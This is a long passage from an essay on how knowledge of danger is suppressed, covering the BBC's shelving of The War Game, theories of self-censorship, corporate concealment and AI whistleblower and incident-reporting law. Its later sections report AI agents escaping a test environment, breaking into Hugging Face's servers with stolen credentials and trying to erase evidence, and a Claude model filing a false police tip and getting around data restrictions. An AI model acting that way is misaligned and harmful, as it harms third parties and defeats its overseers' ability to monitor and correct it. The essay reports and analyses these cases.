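In his final version of 6 October, Trend wrote that the difficulty was to find "some reason for suppressing the film which would not stir up controversy". He recommended that ministers watch it and judge for themselves. Harold Wilson, the prime minister, disagreed and decided on 12 October that the government would offer no view, though officials could give Normanbrook theirs in private and suggest ways of presenting the film, such as following it with a discussion. The home secretary, Frank Soskice, passed on a similar view the next day. He was personally against showing the film, but thought the government would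 be in serious difficulty if anyone could say it had discouraged the BBC.

On 5 November Trend and two other officials met Normanbrook at the Cabinet Office. Trend told him the government had no view. He then criticised the film's account of how the war began and its treatment of civil defence. He advised the BBC to consider changing the film or adding a discussion if it went ahead with the broadcast. Normanbrook said that he personally did not want the film shown. Afterwards he reported to Greene that "Whitehall will be relieved if the BBC decides not to show it".

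Historians have found no document that records the final decision. On 26 November the BBC announced that it had judged the film "too horrifying for the medium of broadcasting". In the full statement, the BBC added that the decision was its own and did not result from "outside pressure of any kind". Civil servants copied the statement into a parliamentary briefing of December 1965, which The National Archives now holds.

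By then Watkins had left the BBC and told the *Sunday Times* that outsiders had seen the film, so MPs asked questions. Wilson replied that the government had told the BBC it had "no observations to make" on whether to show it, according to Hansard (1965), the official record of Parliament. This was true of the government's formal position, but Wilson did not mention that the Cabinet Secretary had written a list of possible objections and discussed several of them with the BBC's chairman. A Home Office minister was a little more open in the Lords on 21 December, saying that the BBC had invited the officials and that they had reported to ministers, according to Hansard.

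The film reached cinemas in 1966 and won an Oscar the next year. Peace groups hired copies for public meetings, but the BBC kept it off television until July 1985, when it aired in a season marking forty years since Hiroshima. The BBC had already broadcast *Threads*, another harrowing drama about a nuclear attack on Britain, in 1984.

### Who banned it?

In *The BBC and the Censorship of The War Game (1965)*, Chapman (2006) argues that Normanbrook was responsible for the censorship and that Greene supported him. He rejects Watkins's view that there was a conspiracy to hide the truth about nuclear war, and explains the decision by institutional and cultural factors at the BBC. The media scholar Mike Wayne accused Chapman of making excuses for a broadcaster that was too close to the state. Cook also thinks the two men at the top of the BBC wanted the film stopped, but he emphasises how closely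 they worked with Whitehall to stop it. In *The War Game*, an article in The Conversation, he called the censorship "entirely consensual" at the BBC's most senior levels.

*The BBC, the State and Cold War Culture* (Shaw, 2006) treats the ban as part of the BBC's long relationship with the state during the Cold War. The BBC broadcast to much of the world, and no other media organisation with that reach could match its reputation for impartiality. A visible government ban would have damaged this reputation, which helps to explain why everyone involved was so anxious for the BBC to appear to have acted alone.

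The historians disagree partly because the word "banned" covers four different things. Each would leave different evidence:

| | What happens | What would show it | Evidence on *The War Game* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The state orders the broadcaster not to show the programme | A directive, or testimony from those who gave or received it | One minister's recollection in 1998 |
| Informal pressure | Officials let the broadcaster know what they would prefer | Contact before the decision, and a change of plan after it | The meeting of 5 November |
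| Anticipation | The broadcaster guesses what the state wants and acts on the guess | Signs that it meant to drop the programme before officials gave a view | The lunch of 8 September |
| Editorial judgement | The broadcaster applies its own standards | The same treatment of programmes that worry no minister | The BBC's statement and Greene's later testimony |

There is little evidence of a direct ban. The Independent's *Peter Watkins* reports that Tony Benn, Postmaster General in 1965, said in 1998 that Soskice had "ordered" him to send the BBC a directive not to show the film. This conflicts with Soskice's recorded view of 13 October. Benn might have been remembering an earlier stage, since Cook suspects that Soskice first favoured a ban and changed his mind after Wilson's decision. But Cook's detailed account of the files mentions no directive.

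The BBC came under some informal pressure. Normanbrook left the meeting on 5 November knowing what Whitehall officials hoped for. At the time, Wilson was publicly attacking the BBC and Bowden was chairing a committee on how to fund it. But although the officials criticised the film, they also suggested ways to show it, and there is no record of anyone threatening the BBC. The pressure in 1955 was much heavier and led the BBC to change its plans.

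Cook gives too little credit to editorial judgement. He emphasises Trend's remark that this was not a horror film, but that is evidence of how civil servants reacted, not of how Greene did. Greene later said that the film had horrified him more than it had Normanbrook and that he had opposed showing it from the start. According to Flanagan, in *In Review*, the BBC also worried that isolated and elderly viewers might take the film for real news. However, Normanbrook's letter to Trend, written before there was any row to manage, was about the deterrent, which counts against horror as the main reason for not showing the film. The BBC also consulted the Ministry of Defence, which it would not have needed to do if it had simply found the film too upsetting.

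Anticipation explains the decision best, because the BBC's leaders expected the government to want the film stopped and prepared to stop it before the government had formed a view. When Wilson declined to say what he wanted, they went ahead anyway. Normanbrook had been present when Macmillan proposed the informal arrangement in 1955, and he followed it ten years later without a reminder. By the definitions used here, this was mainly self-censorship by the BBC as an institution, but it was censorship for Watkins, who wanted the public to see his film and had no say in the decision.

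### A rebuttal without suppression

Sixty years later, another government objected to a film about nuclear attack. In Kathryn Bigelow's thriller *A House of Dynamite* (2025), American interceptors fail to stop a missile heading for Chicago. On 16 October 2025 the Missile Defense Agency, the part of the Pentagon that runs the real interceptors, disputed the film's accuracy in an internal memo. According to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2025), the memo was meant to keep the agency's leaders from being "surprised" when the subject came up.

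According to TheWrap's *Pentagon Insists ‘A House of Dynamite’ Nuclear Attack Is ‘Vastly Different’*, the memo claimed that the interceptors had shown "a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". Grego (2025), in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, points out that there were only three tests in the last decade. A system that worked half the time would pass three tests in a row one time in eight. Across all 20 intercept tests since 1999, the system failed about half the time. All were simpler than a real attack, since none included the decoys and other countermeasures that would seriously challenge the system. Grego is a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the programme, but her count is easy to check. Senator Markey's office (2025) published a letter asking the Pentagon to produce the data behind its claim.

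The Pentagon was misleading about the interceptors, but on the available evidence it did not suppress anything about them. *A House of Dynamite* stayed on Netflix, and there is no report that the agency asked anyone to cut or withdraw it. The memo was marked as not for public release, according to The EurAsian Times' *“Nuclear Attack” On Chicago, U.S. Missile Defense Shield Fails*, but this kept private the agency's response to a film, not the test record. That record was already public, so critics could answer within days. Trend and his colleagues could likewise have let the BBC show Watkins's film and then argued with it on air, in the kind of discussion Wilson had suggested.

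### Why people keep quiet together

At the BBC, a few powerful people knew one another and could settle things over lunch. Two theories describe how silence can also spread through a large group whose members never discuss it.

In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that people fear isolation and constantly watch which opinions are gaining ground. They speak up when they think their side is winning and go quiet when they think it is losing. Their silence makes their side look weaker than it is, which silences more of them. To test this, she asked people whether they would want to join in if a stranger on a long train journey brought up a controversial subject.

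Later studies found the effect to be real but small. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies and found a correlation of about 0.1 between thinking that others agree with you and being willing to speak, which explains around 1% of the variation in willingness to speak. Many of these studies asked people about imaginary conversations, though, and people may behave differently when speaking could damage their careers.

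In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran argued that social pressure leads people to claim opinions they don't hold, as well as to keep quiet about those they do. He called such false claims preference falsification. They distort apparent public opinion more than silence does, because they add a voice to the other side as well as removing one from the unpopular view.

In a hypothetical field of 100 scientists, 70 privately think that a technology is dangerous and 30 don't. All 30 say so freely, but only five of the worried scientists speak up. A newcomer hears from 35 scientists, five of them worried, and concludes that about one in seven is concerned, when the true figure is seven in ten. If another 20 of the worried scientists mock the idea to fit in, the newcomer hears five scientists express concern and 50 dismiss it, and the concern seems eccentric.

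Kuran's theory also explains how such a silence can end very suddenly. Suppose that of the 70 worried scientists:

- 5 speak whatever anyone else does;
- 15 will speak once 10 people are speaking;
- 20 will speak once 20 people are speaking;
- 30 will speak once 40 people are speaking.

With five speakers, nobody else speaks. But if five of the group of 15 lose patience and speak anyway, there are ten speakers, which is enough for the other ten in their group to join them. The total rises to 20, then 40, and finally 70, though nobody's private opinion about the technology has changed. If the group of 20 had been waiting for 25 speakers instead, the process would have stopped at 20. Observers can't see these thresholds, and Kuran thought this was why almost everyone failed to predict the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe.

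### AI researchers before and after 2023

Both theories require a gap between what people think and what they say. Anonymous surveys give some idea of what researchers thought about the risk of human extinction from AI before many of them shared their views in public.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. That is a high figure for people to give about their own field. Researchers talked about the subject much less in public, and some prominent ones ridiculed it. In 2015, for example, Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

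In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google and said he had done so to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to its introduction, people could find it difficult to voice such concerns, and the statement was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that many people in the field expressed these worries in private, although their colleagues believed that only a handful had them.

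This looks a lot like Kuran's model, and the survey figures fit it too. The median estimate of an extremely bad outcome was still 5% in 2022 and 2023, so private opinion, as far as the surveys measured it, had hardly moved while public speech changed enormously.

There are other explanations, however. Some of the most important people had changed their minds. Hinton said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. GPT-4, a much more capable language model than the public had seen before, had come out in March. Hinton had been free to speak earlier but had less to warn about, so his case is weak evidence of self-censorship about the risk itself. His reason for leaving Google does show that he felt some restraint as an employee.

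Many other researchers had probably not thought about the question. Someone who answers "5%" on a survey but doesn't otherwise raise the risk is not necessarily hiding a serious worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources. This is a basic argument for expecting danger, and researchers who haven't heard of it can't be censoring it. Most of the researchers invited to the larger surveys did not reply, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest.

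Self-censorship probably kept some AI researchers quiet before 2023, but nobody knows how many. Hendrycks's testimony is the most direct evidence, though he was trying to persuade people to speak up. A better test would compare what researchers say anonymously with what they say under their own names.

By 2026 the subject was no longer taboo. Hinton and Bengio had backed a public call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The Anthropic researcher whose estimate Senator Moreno quoted had given it openly, though it was far more alarming than the median in the anonymous surveys. In some circles, pressure to conform could now discourage people from expressing doubts about the danger, since Kuran's theory applies to any opinion that becomes expected. But well-known sceptics such as Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, still dismiss the danger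 openly.

Researchers can now say, without losing their reputations, that AI might kill everyone. They are less free to describe what they have seen inside the companies that build it, because many work there under contracts that require confidentiality.

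## Suppression by companies

A company has a lot of power over its staff, who have signed contracts with it and hold much of the existing knowledge about the dangers of its products. It cannot classify documents or send censors to newspapers.

### What a company can do to keep information in

Under a confidentiality agreement, an employee promises not to disclose what they learn at work. Nearly every technology company uses one, since staff could otherwise take its trade secrets to a rival. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company at all, even using only public information. It forbids an employee from telling a journalist that the company is reckless, which a confidentiality agreement alone would allow as long as they didn't reveal private details.

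These promises are effective because breaking them can be expensive. AI companies pay their staff partly in equity (shares or similar rights to the company's value). If a contract lets the company cancel that equity, or stop a former employee from selling it, one critical interview could cost them most of their savings, so the company may never need to sue. Dismissing an employee is a cruder method, but it also leaves colleagues wondering what they can safely say.

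Companies usually review their researchers' papers before publication. In 2020 Reuters reported that Google had told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on sensitive topics. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI, left in 2024 and gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too tight for him.

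A company can also delay the news of an accident until it matters less, or pay to cast doubt on what outsiders have found. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes the best-known example of the second tactic. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and kept calling for it for decades.

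### Why bad news fails to travel upward

Warnings often stop before they reach a company's executives. Dmitry Chernov and the physicist Didier Sornette studied more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters, including those at Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They concluded that the concealment of information about risk was a common root of the disasters. According to Sornette's *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), they identified more than thirty recurring causes of concealment, including employees' fear of blame, bosses who made it clear that they wanted no bad news, the pursuit of short-term profits, and regulators who had grown too close to the industry they supervised.

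Warnings can be suppressed within a company without anyone coordinating it. If an engineer's warning has to pass through four managers to reach someone who can stop a project, and each manager passes on unwelcome news 70% of the time, fewer than a quarter of the warnings will arrive, even though each manager passes on most of the ones they receive.

Sornette's textbook example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after a launch at 2°C. The cold had stiffened the rubber seals, or O-rings, in one of its booster rockets. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against the launch in a call with NASA the night before. NASA managers on the call objected to this advice, and the company's managers then overruled their engineers. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch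 never heard about the disagreement.

As Sornette writes, the engineers had data showing that damage to the seals increased sharply in the cold, but nobody on the call had put it together properly. They compared only the flights with damaged seals, some of which had taken place in warm weather. The pattern became obvious when the commission added the flights without damage. Heat had damaged seals on all four flights at 17°C or below, but there were only three such incidents in twenty flights at 19°C or above. Part of the failure was bad analysis, which is easy to mistake for concealment when one knows how the flight ended.

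The study of 500 disasters has the same weakness as the engineers' comparison, because it leaves out the cases in which nothing went wrong. For example, 20 out of 1,000 factories might have a disaster, and investigators might find hidden warnings at 18 of those 20. If managers also hid warnings at 98 of the 980 safe factories, then factories with hidden warnings were nearly 70 times as likely to have a disaster as the others. But if managers hid warnings at 882 of the safe factories, the disaster rate was 2% with or without concealment. Chernov and Sornette's cases cannot show which is closer to the truth, and investigators rarely search for ignored warnings at companies that haven't had a disaster.

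Their work is much better evidence of how concealment happens than of how often it ends in disaster. It also suggests that many companies mislead the public about a danger because their own leaders have been misled about it.

### Exxon's projections and its public statements

In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the oil company's management committee that burning fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. Exxon then funded serious research on the question, and decades later outsiders could compare the results with observed temperatures.

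In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected every projection of global temperature they could find in ExxonMobil's internal documents and in papers by its scientists from 1977 to 2003. Depending on the method of comparison, 63–83% of the projections accurately predicted the warming that followed. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.2°C of warming per decade, and their forecasts were about as accurate as those of independent academics and governments. They also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable around the year 2000.

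Exxon publicly belittled climate projections like those its own scientists had made. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said such projections were based on "completely unproven climate models" or "sheer speculation". A 2017 study by Supran and Oreskes compared the company's documents by audience. About 80% of the internal documents and of the peer-reviewed papers that took a position accepted that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12% of the company's paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times* did so, and 81% expressed doubt.

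ExxonMobil responded to the 2023 study by saying that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It cited a New York judge who in 2019 had cleared the company of misleading investors and praised its staff's diligence. That case concerned how Exxon accounted for the future cost of climate regulation, so the verdict has little bearing on its advertisements. The company's stronger argument is that its researchers published dozens of scientific papers in journals that anyone could read. Mobil, a separate company until it merged with Exxon in 1999, had also placed many of the newspaper advertisements.

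It is well established that Exxon's projections were accurate and that its public statements differed from them. Exxon left its findings in the journals, so it did not simply hide the science, but it spent money to persuade a much larger audience that nobody could be sure. This worked in much the same way as the campaigns against climate science that Beard and Bronson describe, except that Exxon could have learned from its own staff that the doubt was overstated. The company and its critics still disagree about whether executives intended to deceive people.

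### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

No comparable archive exists for AI companies. What outsiders know comes from leaks, former employees, official letters and the companies' own reports.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention the agreement itself. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

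Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to equity, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Altman may have signed them without reading them closely, so they don't prove that he lied. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

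OpenAI's contracts with former employees probably silenced some of them, but nobody can say how many. The contracts banned both criticism and any mention of the ban, much as American censors did in occupied Japan. Readers who noticed that few former employees criticized OpenAI therefore could not know that those employees had been paid to stay silent.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety call for right to warn* reprinted it in full. Only seven of the signers gave their names, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. The signers wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies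 that may be failing to address these issues". They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to set up an anonymous way of reporting risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation, and to protect employees who went public after every other route had failed.

OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company also pointed to its existing anonymous "integrity hotline". A hotline helps when a middle manager doesn't pass on a problem, but it is much less useful for complaints about the leadership, because the company they lead runs it.

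That summer, in a letter released by Senator Schatz's office, senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI protected its own. Altman had told the Senate that regulating AI was essential. Two other Democrats, Warren and Trahan, asked him about the gap between his public comments on safety and reports of how the company behaved.

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that April. In June he said on a podcast that he had angered managers by sending the board a memo on weak security. He said the official reason for his dismissal was that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers, after removing anything he thought sensitive. Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, found the story troubling but warned that it was only Aschenbrenner's side. OpenAI later told the *New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to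 his departure. Two years later, the company had an almost identical argument with three other researchers.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

The background was the worst known accident in AI testing. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate with Redwood Research, another safety group.

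In this case, bad news had reached at least part of the way up the company. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), OpenAI admitted in its August technical report on the accident that it had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue.

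The *New York Times* reported on 29 September that, months before the break-in, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The *Times* reporters had seen the messages. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the company, quotes the newspaper's summary in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* and demands new management.

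Two days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, as well as on keeping advanced models easy to monitor. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) set out the two accounts, which differ on almost everything that matters:

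| | The three researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Korbak was told it was how he communicated with METR, Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and Wang that she had accessed an executive's email | All three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, more than once |
| Confidential information | They never gave any to outsiders, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material | They mishandled it, and not only in work with an outside evaluator |
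| Support for the account | Their own recollections, since Korbak received nothing in writing | An internal investigation, with no specifics made public |
| Link to safety | The stated reasons were a pretext | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" |
| Effect on colleagues | Staff are now afraid to speak up | "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" |

Wang's case differs from the others. She agrees that she still had the access to the executive's inbox that OpenAI had given her for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and that the department never did. Her access could have been a real breach of the rules, a technicality that someone used as a pretext, or both. The three also deny telling *The Information*, a technology news site, about the problems with monitoring OpenAI's Astra model that it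 reported on 1 September.

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), an article on a letter to Altman from twenty House Democrats, discusses this. Many people who work in security use that setting habitually, but someone hiding a leak would use it too. If the messages are gone, neither side can easily prove what was in them.

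The House members, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was serious enough to dismiss them. They also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, dated 31 August, had left out the two employees' warnings. They gave the company until 13 November to answer.

OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, two of whom had helped to investigate its worst accident, and has not publicly identified any document or message they mishandled. Its motive is disputed, and the public evidence cannot settle it. The timing looks bad, but OpenAI had invited METR in, opened internal records to it and published its own account of the signals it had missed, which would be unusual for a company intent on secrecy. Employers often keep quiet about dismissals to protect the privacy of those dismissed, but that reason is weak here because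 Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to put its specific concerns to the three in writing.

An unexplained dismissal can silence others, whatever OpenAI intended. If safety researchers know that a dismissed colleague had been talking to outside evaluators, but not which rule the colleague broke, they may decide to talk to evaluators less. So far, the only public evidence that this has happened comes from the three researchers themselves.

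Insiders have made similar complaints about other technology companies. Platformer's 2024 *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle at Meta, Google and OpenAI in which a company sets up a team to study the harm its products might do, loses interest when the work gets in the way of business, and breaks up the team after its members speak out.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

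A case at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how easily slow detection can look like concealment. On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, was carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

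The police filed the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that they learned its source from Anthropic on 7 October. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the tip on 28 September, a date that rests on the company's word. If that is true, 72 of the 81 days passed before anyone at the company knew what the model had done, and the company called the police nine days later. Anthropic couldn't have suppressed the tip before noticing it, so the 72 days were a failure of monitoring. That failure is worrying because a company that takes ten weeks to notice a false police report might be just as slow to notice something worse. Nine days is a short time to investigate and inform the authorities,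 though the police might reasonably have wanted a call on the first day.

Anthropic published the case on 9 October with several others. In some, Claude had worked around restrictions to reach data it was not supposed to have. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) names none of the organisations affected and withholds some detail. Anthropic said that the organisations had asked for this and that it did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems. This is a fair reason for leaving out the names, but the omissions mean that outsiders have to accept Anthropic's judgement that the real-world impact was minimal, except in Philadelphia, where the police gave their own account.

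### Can a company advertise a danger and hide it?

Tobacco companies denied that their product killed people, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It seems odd to accuse the AI companies of suppressing knowledge of the danger, and many critics instead complain that they talk about it far too much.

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that talk of extinction is a lobbying strategy. In early 2023 European politicians were discussing documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the AI Act, then under negotiation, threatened AI companies' profits. In this account, executives warned of the end of civilisation, which made those harms seem small and presented the executives as the only people able to control the technology. Several of them, including Elon Musk, called for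 a pause in March 2023, but none of them paused, and Musk registered a new AI company that same month. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction warning and praising the companies' voluntary rules.

Kayser-Bril is probably right that executives noticed how useful the warnings were, but his evidence for a deliberate strategy is weaker. He considers a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza Hotel possible but unlikely, and he relies mostly on the convenient timing. The warnings also predate the companies' interest in them. Bostrom was writing about extinction from AI in 2002, and the 2016 survey had already found some concern among machine learning researchers. If executives hoped to escape regulation, they only partly succeeded, because the final AI Act placed new duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

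Companies could still be suppressing information even if he is entirely right that the warnings are pure marketing, because general and specific warnings have very different consequences. "AI might kill everyone" is not an accusation against anyone, and no outsider can check it against a company's records. Regulators, customers and opposing lawyers could act on a statement like "Our models were escaping from their test environment in late May, and we let the test run on".

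In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed documents that let the company take equity from former employees. The next month he signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. For the next year, OpenAI publicly treated AI as a possible cause of human extinction, while its departing staff risked losing a large part of their savings if they criticised how it was handling that danger.

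In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to NPR. Altman publicly agreed in September that the industry should slow down. By then, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about its course, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace. Employees were evidently free to discuss the danger in general terms, but the details of the two emails and the executives' reply came from a newspaper and from workers who were not authorised to speak.

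The companies publish many unflattering details. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic reported the false tip. Some alarming disclosures may also be good advertising, since a model that can break out of its test environment sounds powerful. If advertising were the main motive, companies would report their models' feats and hide their managers' mistakes. OpenAI's record only partly fits this pattern. It published the signals it had missed, but according to the House members, it left the employees' warnings out of its reply to Congress.

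Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld details of newly found weaknesses in cryptography, which could have given attackers the means to do harm. An email complaining that nobody is watching the tests is of little use to an attacker once the company has fixed the problem, but the public can learn a great deal from it about how carefully the company works.

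### What the law requires

If the companies' own incentives favour general warnings, the particulars have to come from someone whom the law either obliges or protects. Laws on incident reporting do the first and whistleblower laws the second. In December 2026 both are new and incomplete:

| | Duty to report incidents | Protection for insiders |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company |
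| New York, due to take effect in January 2027 | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred | No special rule for AI, though a general labour law protects people who report dangers to public safety |
| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, without undue delay | The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
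| US federal law | No general duty for AI companies | A bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025 |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, goes furthest in the United States, but it defines an incident narrowly. Most of the listed events involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to erase evidence of what they had done, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the law applied. It clearly did not cover the false tip in Philadelphia.

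The deadline is another problem because it runs from the day of discovery. If the law had covered the false tip, Anthropic would have met the 15-day limit with six days to spare, even though the police heard about it almost twelve weeks after the event. A company that monitors its models badly discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. California also exempts these reports from its public records law, so the public may not learn about incidents that officials know about.

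SB 53's protection for employees also has gaps. It covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, which leaves out most engineers and all contractors. It protects them when they go to the authorities or a responsible person inside the company, but not when they talk to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. Korbak and Balesni therefore could not rely on it simply because they had been talking to a safety group. They would need to show that OpenAI had punished them for raising a catastrophic danger through a route the law recognises.

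European law gives whistleblowers more protection. The directive covers contractors and former employees, and it protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But it works through the national laws of member states, and most of the researchers at the leading companies are in the United States. The AI Act also mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. OpenAI blamed the break-in on an internal model, which Constantin notes Europe's rules may not cover.

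Federal oversight of AI companies in the United States is still mostly voluntary. At the White House in September 2026, the heads of the big AI companies signed principles for policing themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding". Carson (2026), a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that this is not enough. He wants companies to be required to report serious incidents during internal training and testing, as airlines and banks must report theirs, and to keep the logs. He points out that METR and Redwood could investigate the break-in only because OpenAI let them, on its timetable and within limits it set. Altman and his counterpart at Anthropic, Dario Amodei, have since promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, but no federal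 law would stop them from withdrawing it.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. Existing federal laws mostly protect people who report a crime or another violation, and building a dangerous AI system is usually legal. The bill would also stop companies from making staff waive their rights under it. It would protect reports to regulators, Congress and superiors within the company, but not disclosures to the public.

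## Denial: when people know and look away

Laws that make companies report accidents help only if somebody takes notice of the reports. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Yet only about 1% named technology that autumn in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a regular survey that lets people name any problem. Campaigners against nuclear weapons have complained for decades about a similar mismatch, which they usually call denial.

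### Three forms of denial

In *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) classified denials of atrocities by what a person refuses to accept. In the early 1990s he had worked with the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem on a study of the torture of Palestinian detainees. The media covered the study heavily and reprinted its drawings of the methods. Officials replied that the torture didn't happen, that what happened wasn't really torture, and that it was justified anyway. Soon hardly anyone discussed the torture, although everyone now knew about it.

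*Literal denial* is "the assertion that something did not happen or is not true". General Groves did this in August 1945 when he dismissed reports of radiation sickness as Japanese propaganda. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, someone who still insists that AI systems only do what people tell them to is also in literal denial.

In *interpretive denial*, people accept the facts but give them "a different meaning from what seems apparent to others". Groves moved on to this when he admitted the radiation deaths but called them pleasant. An engineer who called the Hugging Face break-in an ordinary software bug would be doing something similar.

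In *implicatory denial*, a person accepts the facts and their usual meaning but denies or plays down "the psychological, political or moral implications that conventionally follow". The British Foreign Office came close to this when it agreed that nuclear war would be devastating and gave that as a reason not to study it. Another example may be a voter who thinks AI will probably kill everyone but never considers this when choosing a candidate.

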